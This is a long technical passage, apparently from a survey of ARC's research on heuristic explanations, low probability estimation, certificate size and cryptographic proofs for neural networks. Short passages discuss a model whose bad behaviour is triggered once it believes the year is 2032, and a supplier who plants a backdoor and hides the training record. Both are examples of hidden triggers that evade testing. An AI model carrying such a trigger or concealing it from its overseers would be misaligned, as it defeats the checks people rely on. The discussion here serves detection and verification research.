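Only the last explanation amounts to a proof, but the earlier ones still receive credit for what they explain. The pattern of NOT gates receives almost no credit by itself, although the full explanation depends on it.

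The gap between a partial and a full explanation grows in larger circuits of the same design. With n inputs, the full explanation takes 3n − 1 bits, while the unexplained behaviour has a surprise of 2ⁿ bits. For 100 inputs, the full explanation takes 299 bits and the unexplained behaviour has a surprise of about 10³⁰ bits. Noticing only the final OR gate still leaves about 5 × 10²⁹ bits to explain.

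Surprise accounting also suggests when to stop looking for a better explanation. The designer of the circuit chose the top half at random, then fixed the bottom half and the final gate so that the output is always true. That took 23 yes-or-no choices, and the explanation has 23 bits, so there is no reason to expect a better one. For a trained network, one would compare the explanation's total surprise with the amount of optimisation that went into training. If a network has only memorised a list of facts, a lookup table counts as a good explanation unless another has a lower total.

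### The matching sampling principle

Surprise accounting compares explanations, but it doesn't specify how accurate an estimate should be. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) proposes that an estimate based on an explanation should be at least as accurate as one from random sampling with the same amount of computation.

Let M be an architecture and θ the parameters of one network. The network takes a context c and an input x and returns a number M_θ(c, x). The task is to estimate the average of this number over random x for a given c. If a tester averages N random runs, the expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by N. Let ε² = 1/N. ARC's conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is as follows.

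For every architecture M there is an estimator G, such that for every choice of parameters θ there is an explanation π, at most proportional in length to θ, such that for every tolerance ε > 0:

1. G(θ, π, c, ε) takes at most a constant times as long as 1/ε² runs of the network.
2. On average over random contexts, G is as accurate as sampling:

   E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))].

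3. G is mechanistic.

The order of these conditions means that one estimator must work for every network of an architecture, while each network has its own explanation. That explanation is fixed before the context is drawn.

The context prevents π from just stating the answer. Without it, π could be the sentence "the average is 0.42", and G could meet the limits on time and error by copying the number, even though π explained nothing. A 100-bit context allows up to 2¹⁰⁰ different answers, far too many to list in an explanation of the permitted length. For G to estimate most of them accurately, π has to contain information about how the network works.

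ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Roughly, a mechanistic estimator deduces the average from the network's structure, without assuming that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose that π contains only a suggested average of 0, and that G runs the network on 100 of its 2ⁿ inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of about 1. A mechanistic estimator returns 100/2ⁿ, because it has computed the output for only 100 inputs and has no structural reason to change the guess of 0 for the rest. If the network always outputs 1, ARC expects that a short explanation of this exists, but G has to be given that explanation.

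*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal overview by ARC's Michael Winer, applies the same rule to number theory. Each whole number up to 2³⁰ scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. A sampler estimates the average score by adding up the scores of m randomly chosen numbers and dividing by m. A mechanistic estimator may check the same m numbers, but it divides the sum of their scores by 2³⁰, on the presumption that the unchecked scores cancel out. Winer concedes that such an estimator could perform terribly if the presumption is wrong.

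If the scores behaved like coin tosses, as the presumption suggests, their sum up to N would typically be about as large as √N. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, is equivalent to the statement that the sum grows no faster than N^(½+δ) for every δ > 0, which is almost the same rate.

ARC argues that if a circuit's average output differs from a heuristic estimate by too much to be chance, something in the circuit's structure must cause the difference. This argument responds to the doubt that deduction can always keep up with sampling, which works without any understanding of the circuit. In ARC's example, a simple heuristic puts the average output of a circuit with 100 inputs at 0.5, but the true average is about 0.49. Ten thousand random samples would reveal the difference. The cause might be that different gates share inputs, and π can include this fact.

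The cause may also be partly accidental. For example, only the first ten inputs might affect the output, and the circuit might happen to return 1 on about 49% of their 1,024 combinations. π then contains only the fact that the other 90 inputs are irrelevant, and G checks the 1,024 combinations. If G has time to check only 512, it assumes that half of the rest return 1. Its expected squared error is a quarter of what 512 random samples would give.

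Because the advantage is that small, the principle requires only that an estimator match sampling. ARC expects an estimator that never does worse than sampling to do far better on trained networks, because training gives them much more structure to exploit.

### Why the advice need not be checkable

In the proofs about group operations, a false explanation π only lowered the proved bound, which was still valid. But ARC's estimator does not check π, so a false explanation can raise or lower its estimate.

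ARC defends this with a case in which the truth cannot be checked quickly. Suppose that a training program tries many random settings of θ and keeps the one with the highest average output. The high average then results purely from the selection and has no cause inside the network. A second program that monitored the training can record in π that θ is an extreme case, but it can't give a short proof of this, and G can't confirm it within its time limit. To make the advice checkable in general, ARC would let G run longer by a factor proportional to the size of θ. For a network with a billion parameters, that could mean a billion times longer, which ARC doubts would be feasible.

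Accuracy would have to come from how the explanation is built. In what ARC calls the "train and explain" version of the principle, an explaining program runs alongside training and builds up π as the weights change. Its running time may be at most a constant multiple of training time. The error bound then holds on average over both the random choices made in training and the contexts. If both programs take equally long, the explanation doubles the computation needed for training, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

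Such an explanation is not a certificate in the sense used so far, because someone who receives a model and an explanation from a developer they distrust cannot confirm the estimate by running a small checker. They would also need evidence that the developer ran the explaining program correctly on the real training process.

### Estimating very rare events

ARC's main use for such estimates is low probability estimation, which means estimating the probability of an event too rare to appear in any sample of practical size. ARC imagines a detector that reads a model's output and reports whether it is catastrophic. If developers could calculate how often the detector would fire, they could train the model to make it fire less often, even if they had never seen a catastrophe.

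Suppose that the detector fires only when three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million, and that an analysis of the model shows the conditions to be independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to find a single case. With the explanation, a tester can measure each condition separately, which takes about three million runs for a rough figure, or about 300 million for an accuracy of 10% on each condition. The estimate depends on the conditions being independent. If the second and third hold whenever the first does, the true probability is 10⁻⁶, a trillion times the estimate.

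A failure probability as small as 10⁻¹⁸ matters because the distribution of inputs can change. If a new distribution makes every input at most a million times as likely as before, the probability of failure also rises at most a millionfold. A failure rate of 10⁻¹⁸ would then be at most 10⁻¹². A billion tests without a failure can only show that the rate is around 10⁻⁹ or less, and a rate of 10⁻⁹ could rise to 10⁻³.

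*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes a model that behaves well until it becomes convinced that the year is 2032. To trigger the bad behaviour in a test, someone would have to forge documents from 2032 that the model finds convincing. With a method that can estimate small probabilities, the tester can instead leave the details open, for instance by filling in the president's name at random, and estimate how likely the bad behaviour is across all the resulting documents. Only a tiny fraction of them would need to convince the model.

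Hilton and Gabriel Wu tried several methods of estimating the probability that a particular token would be a language model's first choice. The trained models had one to four layers and roughly a million parameters, and the probabilities ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000. Each method could use about as much computation as 100,000 runs of the model. The best method that used the model's internal activations split those of the last hidden layer into two parts and combined every first part with every second part. A sample of n runs thus yielded n² artificial cases, assuming that the two parts are independent. This method did better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling, which here altered the inputs instead of the model.

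### Wide random networks

After these experiments, ARC turned to untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies feed-forward networks with random weights, as they are just before training starts. The task is to estimate the average output of one particular network from its weights, when the inputs follow a standard normal distribution.

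Their method, cumulant propagation, carries a description of a probability distribution through the network instead of individual inputs. The two-neuron network from earlier shows how this works if its inputs x₁ and x₂ are standard normal:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

Both sums are normal with mean 0 and variance 2, and they are independent. The ReLU of such a variable averages 1/√π, so h₁ + h₂ averages 2/√π, or about 1.13. This calculation is exact and doesn't require running the network.

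A second layer makes the estimate harder. For example, the input to the neuron ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 2) isn't normally distributed, because h₁ and h₂ are never negative. Treating it as normal, with the correct mean and variance, gives an average output of 0.154, while the true value is 0.202. The normal approximation leaves out the distribution's longer tail towards high values, and correcting for this gives 0.205.

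Cumulants are numbers that describe a distribution. First-order cumulants are the means, and second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances. Third-order cumulants measure lopsidedness, both of single neurons and of combinations of up to three. All cumulants from the third order up are zero for a normal distribution, so these higher-order cumulants measure how far a distribution departs from normal.

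The algorithm sets a highest order K and starts from the known cumulants of the inputs. Multiplying by a weight matrix changes the cumulants by a simple exact rule. At each ReLU, the algorithm replaces the function with a series of polynomials, keeps the most important terms and calculates approximate cumulants for the result. Finally, it returns the estimated means of the outputs.

In a wide random network, each neuron adds up many weakly related contributions, which keeps the distributions close to normal. Wu and colleagues found that the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ, where n is the number of neurons per layer. When they left out two adjustments, one of which handles combinations that contain the same neuron more than once, the error no longer shrank with width.

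To reach a squared error of about ε², sampling needs 1/ε² runs of roughly n² operations each, or n²/ε² in total. The best version of cumulant propagation needs a number of operations proportional to n/ε², a factor of n fewer. The theorem holds for a fixed number of layers, for polynomial activation functions in place of ReLU, and for squared errors ε² no larger than about 1/n².

In experiments with ReLU networks that had four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. With two hidden layers, the factor was around 1,000. With eight, the method fell behind sampling when K reached 4. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In running time, the method is often slower than sampling, and ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) attributes this to code that nobody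 has seriously optimised.

The results on rare events matter more for ARC's purposes. Wu and colleagues estimated how often an output exceeds a high threshold, using about as much computation as 5,695 runs. Sampling with that much computation is useless for probabilities far below 1 in 5,695. Cumulant propagation had a typical error of less than 30% for probabilities a hundred times lower, around two in a million. It outperformed every other method they tried until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower.

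*Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) applies related methods to other random problems, such as estimating the share of assignments that satisfy a random 3-SAT formula. Such estimates don't conflict with the hardness results above, because an estimated share close to zero doesn't prove that the formula has no solution.

ARC's methods still break down as networks get deeper, even when the weights are random. ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (June 2026) acknowledged this and offered prizes for better methods, whether or not they used sampling. The first phase used networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons, and the best entries tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). The organisers then switched to 16 layers of 1,024 neurons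 to give cumulant methods a better chance.

The contestant jamesrahenry reports that one team tested how far the formulas could be improved by replacing every approximation in the standard formula method with the exact value. Even that version would have placed only about fifth. In jamesrahenry's own comparison, sampling began to outperform the formulas at about 24 layers for a width of 64, but only beyond 48 layers for a width of 1,024.

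### Trained networks

None of these results covers a trained network in full. Training can make particular high-order cumulants large, and an algorithm that drops everything above order K will miss them. ARC suspects that advice could identify which ones to track, and that a program could update the advice after each training step. It compares this plan to a proof by induction, with random networks as the base case and the update as the inductive step. So far ARC has only the base case, and only for wide networks of limited depth.

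One idea is to describe a trained network as a typical draw from a more structured distribution of weights. The advice would specify that distribution, and the estimator would treat the remaining differences as random. ARC already knows that this cannot work exactly as stated, because a network might first scramble its own weights with a function that is hard to invert and then compute with the result. The structure to describe would then be in the scrambled weights.

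The closest attempt at a trained network deals with a network that has one very wide hidden layer, whose incoming weights are random and whose outgoing weights are the only ones training changes. By late 2025, ARC had worked out that the advice should contain the coefficients of a polynomial that approximates the network. The estimator must then sum an infinite series built from these coefficients. ARC could do this by brute force if the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input, but was still looking for an efficient method for more moderate sizes.

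Even very small trained networks are hard to understand. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) presents a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks. The largest that ARC more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. ARC had not fully understood one with 432 parameters, despite substantial effort. Winer wrote in June 2026 that ARC had no non-trivial example in which it fully understood how to identify structure and use it as advice, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". In *Returning to ARC*, written when he came back as its director, Christiano (2026) said that ARC still could not explain even the simplest trained networks to its own standard.

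Partial explanations of much larger networks exist, but ARC asks for more than interpretability researchers usually do. The explanation it wants must capture everything the network has learned in a form that an algorithm can use, even if people can't read it.

### Objections and ARC's replies

A new discovery can overturn a heuristic estimate at any time, as in the example of the three one-in-a-million conditions. ARC accepts this and wants to reach robust conclusions by searching thoroughly for structure. It argues that when an estimate fails, it fails for a reason, and that adding this reason to the explanation repairs the estimate. This is plausible as a research method, since physicists and mathematicians work similarly, but it is less reassuring to someone who has to decide today whether to deploy a model. Surprise accounting is a test of whether the search has gone far enough, but nobody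 has yet applied it to a large network.

An adversary could also hide structure on purpose. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be rewritten so that no efficient observer learns more from the code than from running it. Winer concedes that if somebody scrambled a network's weights this way, analysing them after training would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC proposes instead to watch training and record each piece of structure as it forms. This could help a developer who fears that training has produced something unwanted, but not a customer whose supplier planted a backdoor and kept the real training record secret.

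Even an honest developer needs a way to find the explanation. Christiano says ARC's plan rests on two bets. The first is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour, so gradient descent could find both. He thinks the second is less than 50% likely to be true.

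Another objection is that the matching sampling principle, even if true, gives no worst-case guarantee. It limits the average error over many contexts, and the error in a particular context may be much larger. ARC considers worst-case proofs about large networks unworkable, so it tries to approach the worst case by estimating the probability of rare events. If a tester can describe a broad distribution that includes the dangerous inputs, a good estimator should detect the danger even when those inputs are extremely rare, but the tester still has to think of such a distribution.

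That distribution must also have a mathematical description. The normal inputs in the experiments have one, but the requests of real users do not. Winer would learn the distribution of real inputs from samples and analyse the model mechanistically. He argues that sampling is acceptable for the outside world because nobody has optimised it to look safe, whereas training has optimised the model to look good to its developers. ARC had spent very little time on this problem by June 2026.

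Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI overtakes human researchers. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

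## Whether a faithful certificate must be as large as the model

ARC expects explanations of neural networks to be long. In *Competing with sampling*, ARC writes that an explanation "could be as large as the neural net itself", and the matching sampling principle accordingly lets the advice π grow in proportion to the number of parameters. That is an upper limit, and ARC does not claim that shorter explanations never exist. A stronger argument concludes that a certificate of a large network must be about as large as the network:

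1. A faithful account of a network determines its output on every input.
2. Picking out one of N possible behaviours takes log₂ N bits.
3. Large networks memorise unrelated facts in proportion to their number of parameters, and unrelated facts have no shorter description.
4. A faithful account is therefore about as long as the list of parameters.
5. A certificate of good behaviour has to be a faithful account.

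For a network full of memorised facts, the argument is right up to step 4, apart from a constant factor. Step 5 is false.

### Counting behaviours

Suppose a model answers three questions, each with A, B, C or D. It has 4³ = 64 possible behaviours, and six bits are enough to give each one its own description. Only 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63 descriptions have five bits or fewer, counting the empty one, so at least one behaviour needs a description of six bits.

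In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) applies the same count to computer programs. He measures a model's complexity by the length of the shortest program that reproduces all its outputs, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. At most 2^(k+1) − 1 functions have a program of k bits or fewer. He proves that any explanation less complex than the model must differ from it on at least one input, because the program for an explanation that agreed everywhere would also be a program for the model, and shorter than the model's shortest.

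This theorem allows the difference to be confined to a single input. It also measures size by the shortest program, which can be much smaller than the list of parameters. For example, Gross and colleagues trained their transformers on random sequences. A program of a few kilobytes could generate those sequences from a seed, repeat the training with the same rounding, and reproduce all 8,320 weights, which take up 33 kilobytes at 32 bits each. That program is a perfect explanation in Rao's sense, although it reveals nothing about how the model works. This method fails for language models because their training data are larger than the models themselves. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model with 8 billion parameters, or 32 gigabytes, trained on about 7 terabytes of text.

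Allowing some error can make a description much shorter. Rao considers functions of d inputs between 0 and 1 whose output changes by at most L per unit of distance. To describe such a function to within δ, one can divide the input space into small cubes, with at least L√d/(2δ) along each side, and record one value per cube. For L = 1 and δ = 0.1, this takes 64 values with two inputs and about 249,000 with five. The number of values does not depend on the network's parameter count, but it grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so the method is impractical for images or text.

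Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove a similar limit for models that choose their outputs at random. They call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed program can compute the model's output probabilities from it to any accuracy. Apart from small terms, their theorem is

average of −log₂ Q(y | x) + average length of the explanation ≥ average complexity of y given x,

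where x is an input, y the correct output, and Q(y | x) the probability that the model gives to y. If the environment is complex and the model predicts it well, the first term is small and the explanation must be long. Suzuki and Wang conclude that researchers should explain only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its application.

The theorem is correct, but it cannot show that an explanation must be as large as a language model. A program can always print an output word for word, so the complexity of an output cannot be much greater than its length. For answers of 1,000 words, or about 6,000 characters, the theorem never requires an explanation longer than about 48,000 bits, while a model with a billion parameters at 16 bits each takes up 16 billion bits.

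### How many facts a network holds

Memorised facts give the argument better support. A network with W weights of b bits each has 2^(bW) possible settings. If there are K questions with V possible answers each, there are V^K possible lists of answers. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) derives from this that a network able to store any such list needs

bW ≥ K log₂ V.

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, looked for the smallest transformer that could memorise a set of facts without error. The facts had the form "Paris, capital of, France", but with entities paired at random. Their largest set had 49,920 facts with 16,640 possible answers each, or about 700,000 bits. At 16 bits per weight, the counting bound requires at least 43,750 weights. The smallest transformer that succeeded had about 321,000 weights, so it stored about 2.2 bits per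 weight.

Basareh and colleagues emphasise a different result, that capacity grows exponentially with the transformer's width. But width does not account for the growth of the model's table of entities, which has one row per entity and contained 99% of all parameters in the largest experiment. When Basareh and colleagues counted every parameter, they found between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter for the six largest sets, with signs that the figure was levelling off. The exponential result therefore does not seem to contradict the idea that facts need parameters in proportion to their number.

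Morris and colleagues trained models on random sequences of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each sequence contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. They used larger and larger training sets until the amount memorised stopped rising, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

Other estimates are lower. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 bits per parameter for small transformers that memorised random labels. *The AI Hippocampus* (2026), a survey, gives 2 bits, even for weights stored at 8 bits, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports a range of 2 to 4 from earlier work. The estimates differ partly because of the length of training. Basareh and colleagues cite experiments in which models held 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times,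 but only 1 bit after 100 times. All the measured values are lower limits on what an architecture could hold, because training may miss the best weights.

A network filled with random facts at 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter therefore cannot be described completely in fewer bits. For a billion parameters, that is 250 to 450 megabytes, between an eighth and a quarter of the 16-bit file. A computer can process this easily, but a person would have to read as much text as 500 to 900 novels.

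It is less clear how much of an ordinary language model consists of such facts. Real text has regularities, and Morris and colleagues found that models trained on more text than they can memorise start to replace details of individual samples with general patterns. Regularities can also mean that a smaller model is enough. In some of Basareh and colleagues' data, every relation was symmetric, so "a is a sibling of b" implied "b is a sibling of a". With 360 or more facts, a transformer could learn the symmetric data at a smaller width than random data, but only after a thorough search for good training settings. With the usual, more limited search, both kinds of data needed the same width, so the models trained on symmetric facts were larger than those facts required.

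### A checker also has the model

A certificate doesn't have to replace the model, as a description does, because the checker reads it alongside the model. In the example with three questions, 3³ = 27 of the 64 possible behaviours have the property "the model never answers D". Learning the model's full behaviour takes six bits, but learning that it has this property gives only about 1.2 bits, because it narrows 64 possibilities to 27. The verdict is a single bit, yes or no. A checker that has the model can look up the three answers, so it needs no certificate.

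The same holds for any network with finitely many inputs if the checker has unlimited time. The weights already determine whether the property holds, so the certificate adds no information and only saves time. How long it must be to save enough time is a question of computational complexity, which we can't answer by counting behaviours or facts. In the worst case, the answer depends on whether NP equals coNP.

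Some properties of huge networks need neither a long certificate nor a long check. Suppose that a network with a trillion parameters computes a number z and then outputs

1 − ReLU(1 − z).

The output never exceeds 1, whatever the trillion parameters encode, because ReLU is never negative. Networks produced by certified training are a less artificial example. When plain interval bounds are enough to prove that an image classifier is robust around an image, a checker needs no certificate, because it can recompute those bounds in about the time of a few runs of the classifier.

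Memorised facts make checking slower if each could break the property. Suppose a developer wants to prove that a model gives the right answer for at least 99% of the 49,920 facts above. The specification must contain the right answers, which take 700,000 bits, and a simple checker has to run the model on at least 49,421 questions. The certificate can still be empty, so step 3 of the argument can establish at most that the facts lengthen the specification and the checking time.

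### What the checker has to read

The size of the network does set a minimum on checking time, because a sound checker must read every weight that could break the property if it alone were changed. If the checker accepted a network and a certificate without reading such a weight, it would also accept that certificate for a network that differs only in that weight and lacks the property. Its running time is therefore at least proportional to the number of such weights.

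The claim about the earlier two-neuron network was that ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) never exceeds 2.5. If the first x₁ had the weight 3 instead of 1, the output would reach 4, so the checker has to read that weight. For the network that ends in 1 − ReLU(1 − z), only the 1 at the front and the −1 that multiplies the ReLU could break the property, so the checker can ignore the other trillion numbers.

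This minimum assumes that the checker never errs and starts with only the weights. It is also small, since reading every weight once takes about as much work as producing one token, which normally uses them all.

A certificate proportional in size to the network would be tiny compared with a proof that checks every input. GPT-2 small accepts up to 1,024 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, so it has about 10⁴⁸¹⁴ possible full-length inputs. A certificate with one number per parameter would only double the storage. Most current certificates are much larger. Marabou's minimised proofs for the ACAS Xu networks, for example, contain between 4 and 2,400 numbers per parameter.

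The proofs about the largest of four numbers are further from the minimum in checking time than in storage. The sub-cubic proofs take about 250 operations per parameter, and this ratio grows with the model. According to Gross and colleagues, the number of operations includes a term proportional to v²d, where v is the vocabulary size and d is the width. The number of parameters grows only in proportion to vd when v is large. Doubling the vocabulary therefore roughly doubles the number of operations per parameter.

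### Redundancy in the weights

The same transformers seem at first to support the argument that an account must be as large as the model. They have 8,320 parameters, and the sub-cubic proofs leave between 2¹² and 2¹³ dimensions unexplained (4,096 to 8,192). Even when a proof uses a good understanding of the model, the number of unexplained dimensions is between about half the parameter count and nearly all of it.

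The match is largely a coincidence of the model's dimensions. Most of the unexplained numbers are entries in 64-by-64 tables. In a model of this design with a vocabulary of 50,000 and a width of 768, one such table would have 2.5 billion entries, about 32 times the model's parameter count. Gross and colleagues also did not rule out a better explanation that leaves fewer dimensions unexplained, and the sub-cubic proofs guarantee an accuracy of about 70% at best.

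More importantly, unexplained dimensions do not measure the length of a certificate, because the checker computes the tables from the weights instead of receiving them. All 151 models share one theorem and one checking program for each strategy.

The parameter count also overstates how many numbers are needed to specify the model's behaviour. The four attention matrices form two pairs, and each pair affects the output only through its product, so a single matrix of 1,024 numbers could replace each pair. A change of coordinates for the vectors that pass between the model's parts makes another 1,024 numbers unnecessary. In exact arithmetic, the remaining 5,248 numbers determine the model's behaviour.

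Engineers who shrink networks to fit small devices find far more redundancy if they accept small changes in behaviour. Two of their methods are pruning, which removes weights, and quantization, which stores them with fewer bits. Han, Mao and Dally reported in 2015 that they had removed more than 90% of the weights of VGG-16, the 138-million-parameter classifier from VNN-COMP, and stored the rest at low precision. The file shrank from 552 to 11.3 megabytes, or about 0.65 bits per original parameter, with no loss of accuracy. Morris and colleagues mention that language models stored with fewer than 2 bits per parameter keep much of their usefulness.

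Distillation trains a small network to imitate a large one. DistilBERT, a language model from 2019, has 40% fewer parameters than the original BERT and keeps about 97% of its score on a standard set of language tests. Networks can also be sparse from the start of training. Frankle and Carbin found in 2018 that small image classifiers often contain a subnetwork with 10 to 20% of the weights, or fewer, that matches the full network's accuracy when trained alone from the same starting values.

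These results concern accuracy, so a proof about the compressed network does not carry over to the original. A developer can deploy the compressed network instead, which gives the checker fewer weights to read. But the savings are limited. If a network is full of random facts at 2 bits per parameter, compressing it to fewer than 2 bits per original parameter must lose some of them. And even if compression makes networks ten times smaller, their size still grows in proportion to the amount they have to store.

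### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

Counting does not rule out short certificates, but it gives no reason to believe they exist. ARC is optimistic because of a principle from the mathematician Timothy Gowers that apparently outrageous coincidences in mathematics happen for a reason. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a precise conjecture about logic circuits.

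The circuits are reversible, which means that no two inputs give the same output. Each circuit C turns 3n bits into 3n bits. It has the property P(C) if no input that ends in n zeros produces an output that also ends in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time algorithm V, which receives a circuit C and an advice string π, such that:

- whenever C has the property P, V(C, π) = 1 for some π whose length is polynomial in the size of C;
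- V rejects 99% of random reversible circuits, whatever advice of polynomial length it receives.

A random circuit consists of n² layers of n gates. Each gate takes three bits and applies one of the 8! = 40,320 reversible operations on them, chosen at random.

P would be an extraordinary coincidence in such a circuit if its outputs behaved like random strings. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, and each of their outputs would end in n zeros with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so we would expect 2ⁿ violations. The probability of none is about e^(−2ⁿ), which for n = 20 is roughly 2^(−1,500,000). A circuit of this size takes fewer than 240,000 bits to write down, so there are at most 2^240,000 of them, and we would not expect even one to have the property by chance. Some circuits do have it, however. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns n final zeros into n final ones, and V should need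 only this fact as advice.

ARC rejected simpler formulations before settling on this one. The first used ordinary circuits and the property "the output is always 1", but a verifier could satisfy that version by running the circuit on a few inputs and ignoring the advice. Testing doesn't help with the property P, because for large n a violation can be far too rare to find by sampling.

If the conjecture is true, every circuit with this property has an explanation of polynomial length. ARC believes that quasi-linear length, meaning proportional to the circuit's size apart from logarithmic factors, is probably enough. An explanation of this kind about as large as the model would then be sufficient, though a shorter one might also work.

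The verifier V is weaker than a sound checker, since it may accept some circuits that lack the property P. ARC gives the example of a circuit that leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the rest. One would expect only one violation of P in such a circuit, so the chance of none is about 1/e, or 37%. V must accept every circuit of this kind that has P. If nothing else distinguishes these circuits from the ones that lack P, V will accept those too.

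#### The link to NP and coNP

Deciding whether a circuit has P is coNP-hard. Any formula on n bits x can be turned into a circuit that reads x, y and z, each n bits long. The circuit leaves z unchanged if x satisfies the formula and flips every bit of z otherwise. An input with z = 0 then gives an output that ends in n zeros exactly when x satisfies the formula, so the circuit has P if and only if the formula has no solution. If the conjecture required V to reject every circuit that lacks P, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP. It is more plausible because it allows V to err on up to 1% of random circuits.

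With an extra assumption, this error rate could be made as low as desired. A circuit is a false positive if it lacks P but V accepts it with some advice.

1. The advice, together with an input that violates P, is a short certificate that a circuit is a false positive. Recognising false positives is therefore in NP.
2. Recognising circuits that lack P is NP-complete. So there is a polynomial-time translation f that turns every false positive into a circuit without P and every other circuit into one with P.
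3. A new verifier accepts C only if V accepts both C and f(C), each with its own advice.

Circuits with P still pass, because their translations also have P. A false positive passes only if V wrongly accepts its translation too. The extra assumption is that a fixed share of false positives, however small, fails this second test. If half of them fail in each round, seven rounds reduce an error rate of 1% to less than 0.01%.

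This requires longer advice. If the translation squares the size of a circuit, each round doubles the exponent in the limit on the advice's length. After seven rounds, advice that was proportional to the circuit's size s could have length s¹²⁸, which is still polynomial but not compact in any useful sense. The assumption is also unproven, since translations might tend to turn false positives into other false positives.

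#### Doubts about the conjecture

The amplified version counts errors only among circuits that lack P, whereas the original counts them among all random circuits. ARC's Hilton considers the two equivalent if only a vanishing fraction of random circuits have P, which he thinks very likely. If the fraction were larger, he says, P would no longer be an outrageous coincidence and ARC would have to abandon the conjecture.

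A more serious doubt is whether the conjecture is relevant to trained networks. The surprising thing about a trained network is its low average error, which a verifier can confirm by testing a few inputs, as in ARC's rejected first version. A useful conjecture about networks would have to exclude that shortcut. Even for circuits, a verifier might satisfy the conjecture with advice that doesn't describe any structure, and ARC thinks the conjecture is more likely to be true for an unsatisfying reason like this than false for an unsatisfying reason. The conjecture is also only that the advice exists, so it could be true even if nobody can find the advice.

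The conjecture was still open in late 2026. Refuting it would prove that NP ≠ coNP, because a perfect verifier would exist if the two classes were equal. That would in turn prove that P ≠ NP, which nobody has done. Proving the conjecture may be just as hard. ARC suspects that, if true, it is independent of the standard axioms of set theory, because mathematicians may never be able to rule out that some circuit has the property by chance. However, ARC thinks it is realistic to find a particular verifier that probably works. Such a verifier would check heuristic explanations roughly as a proof checker checks proofs.

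## Short cryptographic proofs of long computations

The limits on certificate length described so far apply to checkers that no prover can deceive, however powerful. Cryptographers often require only that deceiving the checker take more computation than anyone can carry out. With this weaker form of soundness, a proof of a few megabytes can confirm a computation of trillions of steps. Cryptographers call such a proof a SNARK, short for "succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge".

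Short cryptographic proofs grew out of work on probabilistically checkable proofs in the early 1990s. Complexity theorists found that a prover can rewrite any NP certificate so that a checker needs to read only a few randomly chosen bits of it. If the statement is false, those bits reveal an error at least half the time, and repeating the check makes a missed error as unlikely as the checker wants. But the rewritten proof is longer than the original, and the prover still had to send all of it. In 1992 Joe Kilian showed that the prover could instead send a short fingerprint of the proof and then reveal only the parts the checker asks about. Two years later Silvio Micali removed the need for interaction by replacing the checker's random questions with the output of a hash function.

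### How the proof becomes short

A hash function turns any file into a short fingerprint, for example 32 bytes long, and nobody can feasibly find two files with the same fingerprint. To commit to a list of a billion numbers, the prover hashes each number, then hashes the fingerprints in pairs, and continues until one fingerprint remains, which it publishes. The prover can then no longer change the list without changing the published fingerprint. To reveal a single number later, it sends the number and the 30 fingerprints needed to recompute the published one, which total less than a kilobyte.

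A few random checks would almost certainly miss one wrong number in a billion, so the prover first encodes the list so that any error spreads to many places. For example, a straight line through the values in the list (2, 3) continues to 4 and 5, so the encoded list is (2, 3, 4, 5). If a cheating prover changes the 3 to a 4, the line becomes steeper and the encoded list is (2, 4, 6, 8), which differs in three places out of four.

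For n numbers, the line becomes a polynomial of degree below n, and the prover records its values at 2n positions. Two different polynomials of this kind agree at no more than n − 1 positions, so their lists differ in more than half of the places. Forty random places all miss the difference with a probability below one in a trillion, whether the list has a thousand entries or a billion. This is a Reed–Solomon code. (Real systems calculate with remainders modulo a prime, which keeps the numbers small.)

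The prover encodes a record of the whole computation, including every intermediate number. Each step must satisfy an equation. For a neuron's weighted sum z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the error z − w₁x₁ − w₂x₂ must be 0. For h = ReLU(z), the product h(h − z) must be 0, and neither h nor h − z may be negative. A computation with a trillion equations has a trillion error terms, and the prover must show that all of them are zero.

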